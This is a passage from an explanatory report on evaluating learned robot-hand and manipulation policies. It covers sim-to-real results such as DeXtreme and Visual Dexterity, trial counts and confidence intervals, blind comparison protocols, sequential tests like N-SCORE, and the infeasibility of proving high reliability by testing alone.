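| Policy | Simulated mean | Real mean | Real median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy on the rebuilt equipment | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
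| New policy, automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

All four policies had a simulated median of 50. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges had a higher simulated mean than the one trained for the same time with automatic ranges, but it reached only a fifth as many targets on the real hand. The simulated test probably favoured it, because the test used much the same hand-chosen ranges as its training. The policies trained with automatic ranges had to cope with conditions they had not trained on directly.

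### Ten trials a day with DeXtreme

Handa and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia repeated the block task with simpler equipment: the four-fingered Allegro hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow hand, and three ordinary cameras in an open laboratory. Training took 2.5 days on eight graphics processors. The fingers sometimes hid the cube and caused errors in its estimated position, so the simulator occasionally gave the policy a completely random position during training.

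The best policy ran ten trials on each of three days, with no upper limit on the number of targets. The median number of targets reached per trial was 14, 20.5 and 12 on the three days, and individual trials ranged from 1 to 112. The hand reached 752 targets and failed 30 times, so about 96% of turns succeeded. At that rate, a robot that made one such turn a minute would fail about every 26 minutes on average.

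The trial with 112 targets accounted for 40% of the first day's total. With a limit of 50, like OpenAI's, the mean for that day would have been 20.5 instead of 27.8. The median of 14 would not have changed.

Ten trials were also close to the most the hardware could run without a break. Handa and colleagues advise resting the hand for a few hours after 10 to 15 trials, tightening its screws and replacing cables. Cables once burned, and smoke came out of the hand. The thumb had a loose wire for most of the experiments. The policy's ability to work with a faulty thumb is impressive, but a buyer cannot judge how long the hand will last from the number of targets reached.

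The team also found that policies trained with the same settings but different random starting points performed quite differently on the real hand. Good results for one network therefore do not show that the training method will produce another equally good one, and each network needs its own test.

### Visual Dexterity and unfamiliar shapes

Chen and colleagues used teacher-student training to train a single policy to turn 150 different objects. Their hand had three or four fingers and pointed downwards, and one depth camera viewed the object. The equipment cost less than $5,000. Unlike the policies for the block, this one had to detect on its own when the object had reached its target, and then stop.

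The researchers tested seven shapes from the training set and five new ones, with 20 trials per object in each set of conditions. A table below the hand supported the object. With hard fingertips, the final error was at most 0.4 radians in 81% of trials with the familiar shapes and 45% with the new ones. Soft fingertips raised the rate for new shapes to 55% and left the rate for familiar shapes about the same, at 79%. In simulation, the rates were 96% for familiar shapes and 85% for new ones.

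The policy sometimes failed by stopping with the object in the wrong orientation. One object's two ends looked nearly the same in the camera's data, so the policy often stopped with that object facing almost the opposite way.

Without the table, the four-fingered hand dropped a toy truck from the training set in 23% of trials and a new, duck-shaped object in 56%. When the hand kept hold of the duck, the policy turned it to within 0.4 radians of the target orientation 75% of the time, so about a third of all attempts with the duck succeeded. In simulation, the hand dropped the duck only about 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from a flaw in the simulator or from the real duck being more slippery.

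They chose the duck partly because it is one of the harder objects. *DexReMoE* (2025) still describes turning complicated shapes in the hand as an open challenge.

### Why the two success rates do not compare

*DeXtreme* and *Visual Dexterity* both studied in-hand reorientation with a tolerance of 0.4 radians, but their figures measure different things. The 96% for *DeXtreme* and the 81% or 45% for *Visual Dexterity* therefore do not show that *DeXtreme*'s earlier policy was better.

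| | Handa and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Allegro, four fingers, object on the palm | D'Claw, three or four fingers, palm down |
| Objects | One cube | Twelve printed shapes, five of them new |
| Sensing | Three colour cameras | One depth camera |
| What counts as success | The cube comes within the tolerance, even in passing | The object is within the tolerance when the policy stops |
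| End of a trial | A drop, or 80 seconds without success | The policy stops, or drops the object |
| Main result | Median of 12 to 20.5 targets in a row | 81% for familiar shapes, 45% for new ones |

Test results depend heavily on how success is defined. In the *DeXtreme* test, the cube can swing past the target and still count as a success. When Handa and colleagues required it to stay within the tolerance for ten frames in a row, the longest run fell from 112 targets to 45, and the range of daily means fell from 20.8–27.8 to 16.6–21.0. They had not trained the policy to hold the cube still. Chen and colleagues found that learning to stop at the target, which a robot must do to use a tool, was harder than learning to pass through it.

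The tolerance matters just as much. Chen and colleagues also scored the same trials with a tolerance of 0.8 radians, which raised the success rate for new shapes from 45% to 75%.

Studies of the same cube task can differ in their targets and hardware. OpenAI's targets all had one face of the block pointing straight up, while Handa and colleagues allowed any orientation. Abuelsamen cites a simulated test in which the LEAP hand turned a cube nearly three times as fast as the Allegro. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the *DeXtreme* task, but its mean of 12.3 consecutive targets comes from a simulator with a fixed amount of randomization. That result does not show that hands have got worse since Handa and colleagues measured 27.8 on real hardware.

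The problem goes well beyond these studies. Abuelsamen found that 98 of the 113 papers in his survey give a criterion for success, and that no two criteria are the same.

### Learning on the physical robot

Training on the real robot avoids the simulator's errors, but a real hand cannot be trained for 100 years. Many methods therefore use human help so that the robot can learn from far fewer attempts.

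*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an influential method in which the robot practises a task while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. The training program stores demonstrations and corrections together with the robot's own attempts, and reuses them many times. It can do this because HIL-SERL uses off-policy reinforcement learning, which can also learn from the actions of a person or a much older policy. PPO cannot reuse data to the same extent because it needs data from a recent version of the policy.

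*ReF-HIL* (2026) builds on this approach. It trains a robot on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. Training for each task begins with 20 successful demonstrations. The robot then practises on its own while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in several directions. The robot is an arm with a simple gripper, so these experiments do not show that the method would work for a hand with 16 or more joints.

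Human corrections also make success rates harder to interpret. If a person steps in just before the robot drops something, the trial may be recorded as a success, but that result reflects the robot and its helper together. *ReF-HIL* tracks human intervention separately from the robot's unaided success, and some of its tests of finished policies allow no intervention. Only tests like these measure the success rate that matters for a robot that will work unattended.

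Other groups, including Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) in *RL-100*, have also trained manipulation policies on real robots. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes earlier methods that use human help for applying reinforcement learning to the entire task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the camera sees. A policy trained at one workbench may therefore face a distribution shift if someone moves a lamp.

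### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. One model can learn many tasks this way, but it imitates the recordings, including their slow or clumsy parts.

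The company Physical Intelligence (2025) added reinforcement learning to such a model in $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$. Its method, RECAP, begins with reinforcement learning on stored data. The robot then attempts a particular task, and people correct it where necessary. The program uses these attempts to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. The network receives this estimate as an extra input during further training, so it can learn from poor attempts without simply copying them.

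The resulting model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made drinks with a professional espresso machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled throughput (the work done in a given time) and roughly halved the failure rate.

These are relative figures, so their meaning depends on the starting point. Halving the failure rate could mean going from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The increase in throughput must also come partly from speed in most cases. Suppose that throughput counts successful completions per hour, that both figures apply to the same task and that each attempt takes as long as before. If the original failure rate is $f$, the success rate rises from $1-f$ to $1-f/2$. This at least doubles the number of successes only if

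$$1-\frac{f}{2} \ge 2(1-f), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad f \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

If the original model failed in 20% of attempts, halving that rate would increase throughput by only 12.5%, and the robot would have to work faster to achieve the rest of the increase. Saving time between movements is harmless, but faster arm movements raise the same concern about collisions as faster walking.

When a robot hand keeps learning from experience, each round of training produces a new policy that the earlier tests did not cover. An operator who updates the model each week would need to decide each time how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

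### From simulators to demonstrations

Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 54 train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and 23 use teacher-student training.

The balance has changed quickly, though. In 2023, papers that trained in simulation outnumbered those that used human demonstrations by 13 to 4. In 2024, demonstration papers were ahead by 18 to 15, and they have stayed ahead since. They make up 8 of the survey's 13 papers from 2026, a year it covers only in part. The demonstration papers include work on vision-language-action models and new equipment for recording people's movements.

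Abuelsamen is an independent researcher working alone, and he did not choose the papers at random from all work on robot hands. Many of his counts are lower bounds, because his data do not distinguish details he missed from details a paper never gave. The shift towards demonstrations is large enough that a few misclassified papers would not reverse it, but the exact shares apply only to his collection.

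The tasks have changed too. Papers on coordinating two hands rose from one in 2022 to 16 in 2025, and papers on using tools rose from two to 15. These tasks are closer to what an employer might want from a robot, but success is harder to define. For tool use, the criteria range from never dropping the object to a four-point scale. A score on a scale depends partly on who gives it, so another laboratory cannot check it as easily as it can check whether a cube is within 0.4 radians of its target.

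Handa and colleagues raised a related problem in 2022, attributing their success partly to a task that they could simulate, reward with a formula and score automatically. All three are difficult for a task such as cooking a meal. Researchers who train a policy from demonstrations don't need the simulator or the reward, but they still need a way to judge whether the meal was a success.

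## Hardware trials and what they measure

Once a laboratory has defined success, it can run the robot repeatedly and count the successes, but the count is easy to misread. A robot that succeeds in all ten trials may have a true success rate of only 70%, and a policy that scores 80% in a short test may be no better than one that scores 60%.

### The binomial model

The usual calculation assumes that every trial succeeds with the same probability $p$ and that no trial affects another. The chance of exactly $k$ successes in $n$ trials is then

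$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This binomial model does not depend on how many joints the robot has or how its policy works, so it applies to both a simple gripper and a humanoid. But a laboratory can easily break its assumptions. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) give two examples from tests of imitation learning: the light changes between trials as the sun sets, or the researchers keep running trials until they have enough good results. They advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first trial. Wear also breaks the assumptions, since a hand whose screws loosen during the day has a different success rate in the afternoon.

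### What 10 out of 10 shows

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Clopper-Pearson method finds its limits directly from the binomial model. The lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a result no better than the observed one would have a 2.5% chance:

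$$P(K\ge k \mid p_L)=0.025, \qquad P(K\le k \mid p_U)=0.025$$

If every trial succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 100%. For 10 successes in 10 trials, the lower limit solves $p^{10}=0.025$, which gives 69.2%. A policy that fails three times in ten on average would succeed in every trial in about one of every 35 sets of ten. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit solves $p^{20}=0.025$, which gives 83.2%, so even this result is compatible with an average of one failure in six trials.

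The Clopper-Pearson interval is cautious and captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually somewhat narrower. With $\hat p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

| Result | Clopper-Pearson interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% |
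| 20 of 20 | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 16 of 20 | 56.3% to 94.3% | 58.4% to 91.9% |
| 12 of 20 | 36.1% to 80.9% | 38.7% to 78.1% |

The last two rows could come from a paper that reports an improvement from 60% to 80%, which would be weak evidence that the second policy is better. Their intervals overlap widely. A direct test can sometimes distinguish two policies whose intervals overlap, but it can't distinguish these. If both policies really succeeded 70% of the time, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more successes in about 23% of such comparisons.

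Vincent and colleagues concentrate on the lower limit because they want to know whether a policy is good enough to use. Putting the whole 5% risk of error on that side raises the limit for 10 successes in 10 trials from 69.2% to 74.1%. They also revive a little-used method that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the limit. Clopper-Pearson is the special case in which the added number is always 0. The randomized limit is at or below the true success rate in exactly 95% of experiments, which avoids the usual excess caution, but two teams with identical results can report different limits. For 10 successes in 10 trials, a draw of 0.5 gives a lower limit of 79.4%, and any draw above 0.95 gives 100%. The method is valid over many experiments, but a customer would be right to distrust a lower limit of 100% that depends on ten trials and a high random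 number.

For graded scores, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of results rather than the average alone. They tighten a standard bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$ to the observed share of runs at or below any score, where $n$ is the number of trials and $\alpha$ is the permitted risk of error. With 50 trials and a 5% risk, the standard bound adds 17 percentage points. If none of the 50 runs scored below half marks, we can be 95% confident that no more than 17% of all runs would.

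### Why precise estimates need about 100 trials

The Wilson interval is widest when half the trials succeed. In that case, the distance from the middle of the interval to either end simplifies to

$$w=\frac{z}{2\sqrt{n+z^2}}$$

Abuelsamen uses this worst case to calculate how many trials a laboratory needs. An interval of 20 percentage points either side requires 21 trials, 15 points requires 39, 10 points requires 93, and 5 points requires 381. He rounds the 93 up to 100. With 100 trials, the interval is 40% to 60% for an observed rate of 50%, and 71% to 87% for an observed rate of 80%.

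Suppose researchers are comparing two policies whose true success rates are 50% and 70%, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that allows 5% false alarms. Abuelsamen calculates that they need 93 trials of each policy if the two sets of trials are independent. They may need fewer if they start both policies from the same positions. Both policies may succeed from easy positions and fail from hard ones, so the comparison depends on the pairs of trials in which one succeeds and the other fails. If that happens in 30% of pairs, 57 pairs are enough, but if it happens in 50%, matching the positions doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

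Trials with new objects need separate treatment. A hundred trials might consist of 20 attempts with each of five new shapes, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. That gives a fair estimate for those five shapes but is weak evidence about shapes in general, because the sample contains only five. Abuelsamen estimates that a ten-point interval requires about 93 different objects. Of the 40 papers in his survey that report how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

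### How many trials researchers run

Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of these do not give the number of trials. Of the other 70, 39 give a number per task or condition, with a median of 15. The most common number is 10, which appears in 16 papers. Another 24 papers give only a grand total, between 12 and 750, and the remaining seven give a number but do not make clear what it covers.

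The worst-case interval extends 23 percentage points either side with 15 trials, and 26 with ten. Many claimed improvements are smaller than that. About two-thirds of papers from 2025 onwards state the number of trials, up from three-fifths before, but the number of trials has not grown.

These counts probably make the field's reporting look a little worse than it is. Abuelsamen first found trial numbers in 55 papers and raised the total to 70 after rereading his notes on the others, so he may have missed more. A few further corrections would not change the typical size of an experiment.

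The time that trials take explains much of this. His proposed protocol for comparing two policies on three tasks needs 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. With a hand like the one in *DeXtreme*, which had to be left idle for a few hours after 10 to 15 trials, the protocol would take weeks. Laboratories can sometimes run fewer hardware trials by combining them with simulated ones, if the two kinds of result agree closely enough.

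### A fair comparison

A large number of trials doesn't help if the researchers, perhaps without meaning to, favour their own policy. They may give it easier starting positions, test it in the morning when the motors are cool, or count a doubtful run as a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, proposed a set of precautions that Abuelsamen treats as the field's reference protocol:

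- Write down the criteria for success before the first run.
- Have someone else apply them.
- Match the starting conditions, using a transparent image of the intended scene laid over the live camera picture.
- Alternate the policies within one session, without telling the operator which one is running.
- Report the numbers of successes and trials as well as any percentage.

The protocol sets no minimum number of trials, but Abuelsamen points out that its own worked example shows the need for one. With 20 trials per policy and a gap of about 18 points, the lower-scoring policy still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one. With ten times as many trials, the same gap would be convincing.

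### The Toyota study

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) applied these precautions on an unusually large scale. A large behavior model is a single policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of recordings, then trained copies further on individual tasks, which is called fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether a fine-tuned copy does better than a policy trained from scratch on one task.

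They ran 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Simulated tests normally used 200. On the real robots, each round of testing went as follows:

1. The operator arranges the objects to match a reference image laid over the camera view.
2. Software runs one policy, chosen in random order, without identifying it to the operator.
3. The operator answers yes-or-no questions about the run, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
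4. The operator restores the scene and repeats the process until every policy has had one turn, then moves on to a new starting condition.

The policies take their turns close together, so a gradual change in lighting or wear affects them about equally. The questions in step 3 include a list of milestones for each task, so a run receives partial credit as well as a pass or fail. Other staff checked the answers for about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, including runs from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the operators on 2.3% of the success judgements and 6.3% of all questions. Even trained observers with written criteria therefore make enough errors to matter when a policy is supposed to fail very rarely.

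In the pooled results, the fine-tuned models did better than the single-task policies, both on tasks already in the large model's training data and on new ones. The results for individual tasks were less clear. The fine-tuned model had a statistically higher success rate on only two of five long new tasks with real robots, which included fitting a bicycle brake rotor and slicing an apple. It was ahead on four when measured by the share of milestones completed. The single-task policy never fully set the breakfast table, and a large model fine-tuned on 15% of that task's demonstrations still outperformed it.

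Fifty trials per policy is a lot for this field, but it can still miss large differences. If two policies have success rates on either side of 50%, the gap between them must be about 27 percentage points for an ordinary test with 50 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results on the three tasks with no clear winner on success rate therefore don't show that the policies were equally good.

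The fine-tuned model's advantage was clearer when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks that the large model had seen in training, the fine-tuned model was statistically better on three under normal conditions and on ten under a distribution shift. It was worse on one task under each condition. In the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the robot stayed in its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs, a fault that a pooled average would have hidden.

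The Toyota team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50% so that differences between policies would show. They warn that making a task easier or harder would shift the absolute rates. The study is therefore good evidence about which policy is better but poor evidence of how often either one would fail in a customer's kitchen. It also tested particular trained networks, so it does not measure how much the results would differ after a second training run. Handa and colleagues found considerable differences between training runs for robot hands. After the tests, the Toyota team discovered an error in how they had scaled the data for the large model's initial training. They think the error may have affected that model's results when it was not fine-tuned.

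### RoboArena's comparisons across laboratories

A single laboratory can control its conditions well, but it has only a few robots, rooms and sets of objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the trials across seven institutions. Evaluators compare two general-purpose policies at a time in a double-blind test, and the project combines their progress scores and preferences into a ranking.

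If a policy wins across seven institutions, its lead is less likely to depend on one laboratory's lighting or tables. Pairing also helps, because both policies in a comparison are tested on the same scene. However, a ranking does not show how well any policy performs, since one that completes 30% of its tasks can come first if its rivals complete 20%. Abuelsamen also criticizes *RoboArena* for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy, despite thousands of runs. Without these, it is hard to tell whether policies next to each other in the ranking really differ.

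Each additional comparison increases the risk of a false alarm. Comparing four policies with each other takes six tests, and if each test has a 5% risk, the risk of at least one false alarm can approach 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which here gives 0.83% per test. The Toyota team applied this correction to comparisons within each task, but not across all the tasks in a chart. With dozens of tasks, some differences that look significant are probably due to chance.

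### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

Hardware trials take staff time and break cables, so researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. They cannot do this with an ordinary significance test, because its 5% risk of a false positive holds only if they check the results once, at a time fixed in advance.

Suppose two equally good policies run from matched starting positions. We ignore the pairs in which both succeed or both fail. In each remaining pair, the new policy is as likely to win as the old one. Researchers who apply the ordinary test once, after 20 of these remaining pairs, will conclude that the new policy is better if it has won at least 15. The chance of this is 2.1%.

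Now suppose they check after every pair and stop as soon as the same test is positive. They would stop after five wins out of five, seven out of eight, nine out of eleven, and so on. Each check on its own has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one within 20 pairs is 9.9%. That chance keeps rising with more pairs, and researchers who kept adding pairs indefinitely would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

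A sequential test makes repeated checking safe by requiring stronger evidence to stop early. STEP, which Snyder, Hancock and colleagues published in 2025, does this for trials scored as success or failure. Its stopping rule keeps the total risk across all checks within the chosen limit, but uses nearly all of that limit to reach decisions quickly. In simulated comparisons that allowed up to 1,000 trials per policy, it needed about 95 per policy on average. Such a rule becomes impractical to calculate for more complicated scores.

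### N-SCORE and partial credit

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) developed N-SCORE, a sequential test that also accepts partial credit. They argue that success rates discard useful information, since a policy that completes 90% of a task every time and one that never moves would both score zero.

Each trial of each policy receives a score from 0 to 1. In round $n$, the old policy scores $r_{0,n}$ and the new one scores $r_{1,n}$. The evidence $X$ starts at 1 and changes by multiplication:

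$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big)$$

If $X_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% risk, the evaluator stops the trials and concludes that the new policy is better. If the trials run out first, the result is inconclusive.

The rule works like a series of bets against the claim that the new policy is no better. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes a share $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, in round $n$. The researchers must choose $\xi_n$ before they see the scores for that round. If the claim is true, no bet has a positive expected profit. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 to one in 20, however often anyone checks the results.

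The table shows five rounds with invented scores. For simplicity, the stake stays at 0.5 after the first round, whereas N-SCORE would adjust it.

| Round | Old policy | New policy | Stake | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.75 |

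The evidence is still far below 20. If every later round multiplied it by 1.2, the test would stop in round 19.

Rounds 3 and 4 show why the stake should not be too high. The new policy wins by 0.4 and then loses by 0.4, so its average lead is zero, but the evidence falls by 4% because $1.2\times0.8=0.96$. Larger stakes increase this loss, while smaller ones slow the growth of evidence when the new policy is better. N-SCORE sorts the earlier scores into bins, estimates how often each combination occurs, and chooses the stake that would make the evidence grow fastest. A poor estimate delays the decision but does not raise the risk of a false alarm.

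Snyder and colleagues applied several tests to the Toyota team's existing results for ten long tasks. The totals below combine both policies and count all available trials for any task where a test reached no decision.

| Method | Hardware trials, out of 500 | Simulated trials, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |
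| WSR, an earlier sequential test, partial credit | 260 | 604 |

Partial credit accounts for most of the saving. With the same partial scores, the earlier method needed slightly fewer hardware trials than N-SCORE. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on data from *RoboArena*. It separated all four policies using 1,419 trials, while the earlier method used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them.

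Partial credit also changes what is being compared, from how often each policy succeeds to how much progress it makes on average. In the apple-slicing task, 29 trials per policy were enough to show with N-SCORE that the fine-tuned model made more progress on average, but 50 were not enough to show with STEP that it succeeded more often. A customer who needs finished slices may care little how far an unsuccessful robot got. The scores also depend on how the milestones are weighted, and a policy that gains on three easy steps can outscore one that is better at the single hard step.

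Stopping trials early gives a less precise estimate of each success rate, and an ordinary confidence interval is not valid if the results determined when to stop. Abuelsamen recommends instead reporting a confidence sequence, a set of intervals that remains valid at every check.

The 5% risk is easy to misinterpret. Snyder and colleagues state their main theorem as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better when the test has declared it better. Their proof instead limits how often the test declares the new policy better when it is no better. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes, of which only ten are real improvements. If the test detects eight of those and raises false alarms for 5% of the other 90, it will report about 12 or 13 improvements, and more than a third of them will be false.

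### What a sound trial programme establishes

The hypothetical box-lifting robot placed 194 of 200 boxes on the belt. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. At 60 lifts an hour, that range means 0.8 to 3.8 failed lifts an hour, if the work resembles the test.

The mix of boxes matters as much as the number of trials. Suppose the robot succeeds with 99% of light boxes and 59% of heavy ones. If 5% of the test boxes are heavy, its average success rate is 97%. In a warehouse where half the boxes are heavy, the same robot would average 79%. More trials with the original mix would narrow the uncertainty interval around 97% without revealing this drop. A useful report therefore describes how the testers chose the starting conditions and gives separate results for those likely to be more common in use than in the trials.

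Policy rankings also depend on the test conditions. Abuelsamen cites *Bench2Dex*, a simulated benchmark for pairs of robot hands, in which the best policy under matched conditions was no longer the best when several disturbances occurred together. A buyer who relied on the first ranking could choose the wrong policy for a busy workplace.

With fixed criteria, blind scoring and enough trials, a laboratory can establish an average success rate or a ranking for particular trained policies under the tested conditions. These trials provide much less evidence about rare failures. Even if all 200 lifts had succeeded, the 95% lower limit on the success rate would be 98.2%, which still allows more than one failed lift an hour. Showing that a robot drops only one box in 600,000 would require a far longer test without failures.

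## Can trials guarantee reliability?

No number of successful trials can prove that the next one will succeed. A run of successes can put an upper limit on how often the robot fails, but establishing a low limit takes a very long run.

### The failure-free bound

Under the binomial model, a policy that fails with probability $p$ in each trial has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of succeeding $n$ times in a row. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, a laboratory needs a run so long that a policy with that failure probability would complete it at most 5% of the time:

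$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$ (2.996), rounded. A run of $n$ trials without a failure cannot support a claimed failure probability lower than about $3/n$. This is a one-sided limit, the kind Vincent and colleagues use.

| Reliability per grasp | Grasps needed without a failure | Test time at one grasp a minute | Average time between failures in use |
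|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 5 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 3 weeks, day and night | 1 week |

A robot hand that is 99.9% reliable and makes one grasp a minute fails about once every 17 hours of operation, or roughly once in two working days. Papers on robot hands typically report 15 trials per task. Even if all 15 succeed, they show with 95% confidence only that the hand is at least 82% reliable.

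Good policies can also fail such a test. A policy with a true reliability of 99.99% fails a tenth as often as the 99.9% requirement allows, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 grasps. A laboratory can design the test to allow one failure, but it must choose that rule before starting and run about 4,700 grasps.

### Hours of use and safety functions

For a robot that works continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours. If the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant, the chance of no failure in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to 5% when $t$ is about $3/\lambda$. To show with 95% confidence that the box-lifting robot drops a box less than once in 10,000 hours, its maker needs about 30,000 hours without a drop, or 3.4 years for one robot running day and night.

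Requirements are stricter for safety functions, which prevent harm, for example by stopping the arm when a person comes too close. Suppose the requirement is less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the kind of target that machinery safety standards set. Showing this by trials alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would need 3.4 years, or 15 years if each ran 2,000 hours a year. Even those hours count only if people come near the robots as often as they will in use, because the function is not tested when nobody is nearby.

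### Targets that no test can reach

Aviation has lower targets still. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for a single failure:

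| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A good estimate also needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take longer. The argument is decisive for targets like this one, but it doesn't apply to every robot. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below one per 10 million hours. Both targets for the box-lifting robot are in the range they call moderate, where testing is slow and expensive but feasible.

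Developers normally repair faults as they find them, and a reliability-growth model uses the resulting improvement as evidence. It fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extends it to the finished program. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair, and on the fitted curve each repair cut it to about a quarter. At ten inputs a second, the curve reaches the aviation target after 23 repairs, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of those faults to appear. For the other programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation is also valid only if a curve fitted to a few early repairs stays accurate as the failure probability falls by another 11 orders of magnitude.

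Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found similar diminishing returns in practice when they analysed the testing of a command and control system in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, which leaves the rare ones. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

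Running several programs and taking a majority vote does not remove the difficulty. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the vote goes wrong is about one in 100 million per hour. If they don't, it could be as high as one in 100. Telling the two cases apart would take an impossibly long test. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Two policies trained in the same simulator would probably share weaknesses too, because they learned from that simulator's errors.

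### Even odds of another thousand hours

The failure-free bound is based on how unlikely a series of trials without failure would be if the robot were unreliable. A user is more likely to ask how long the robot will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the unknown failure rate and updates it as results come in.

They begin with an observer who has no idea of the rate $\lambda$ and gives every value equal weight. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about $\lambda$ follows the curve $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that curve:

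$$P(\text{no failure for another } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A robot that has worked for some period without a failure has only an even chance of working for the same period again without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 without a failure and a 9% chance of completing another 10,000. To have a 95% chance of completing the next 1,000, it would need to have already worked for 19,000 hours without a failure.

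Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work out what an observer would have to believe before the test. In one of their examples, the observer wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To do so, the observer must already believe that the chance is 45.8%, so the test adds about four percentage points. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief, and the observer needs good grounds for it.

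### Miles needed for driverless cars

Governments record how often human drivers crash, which gives driverless cars a benchmark that robots mostly lack. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used American figures for 2013 to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat human drivers on safety.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
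|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
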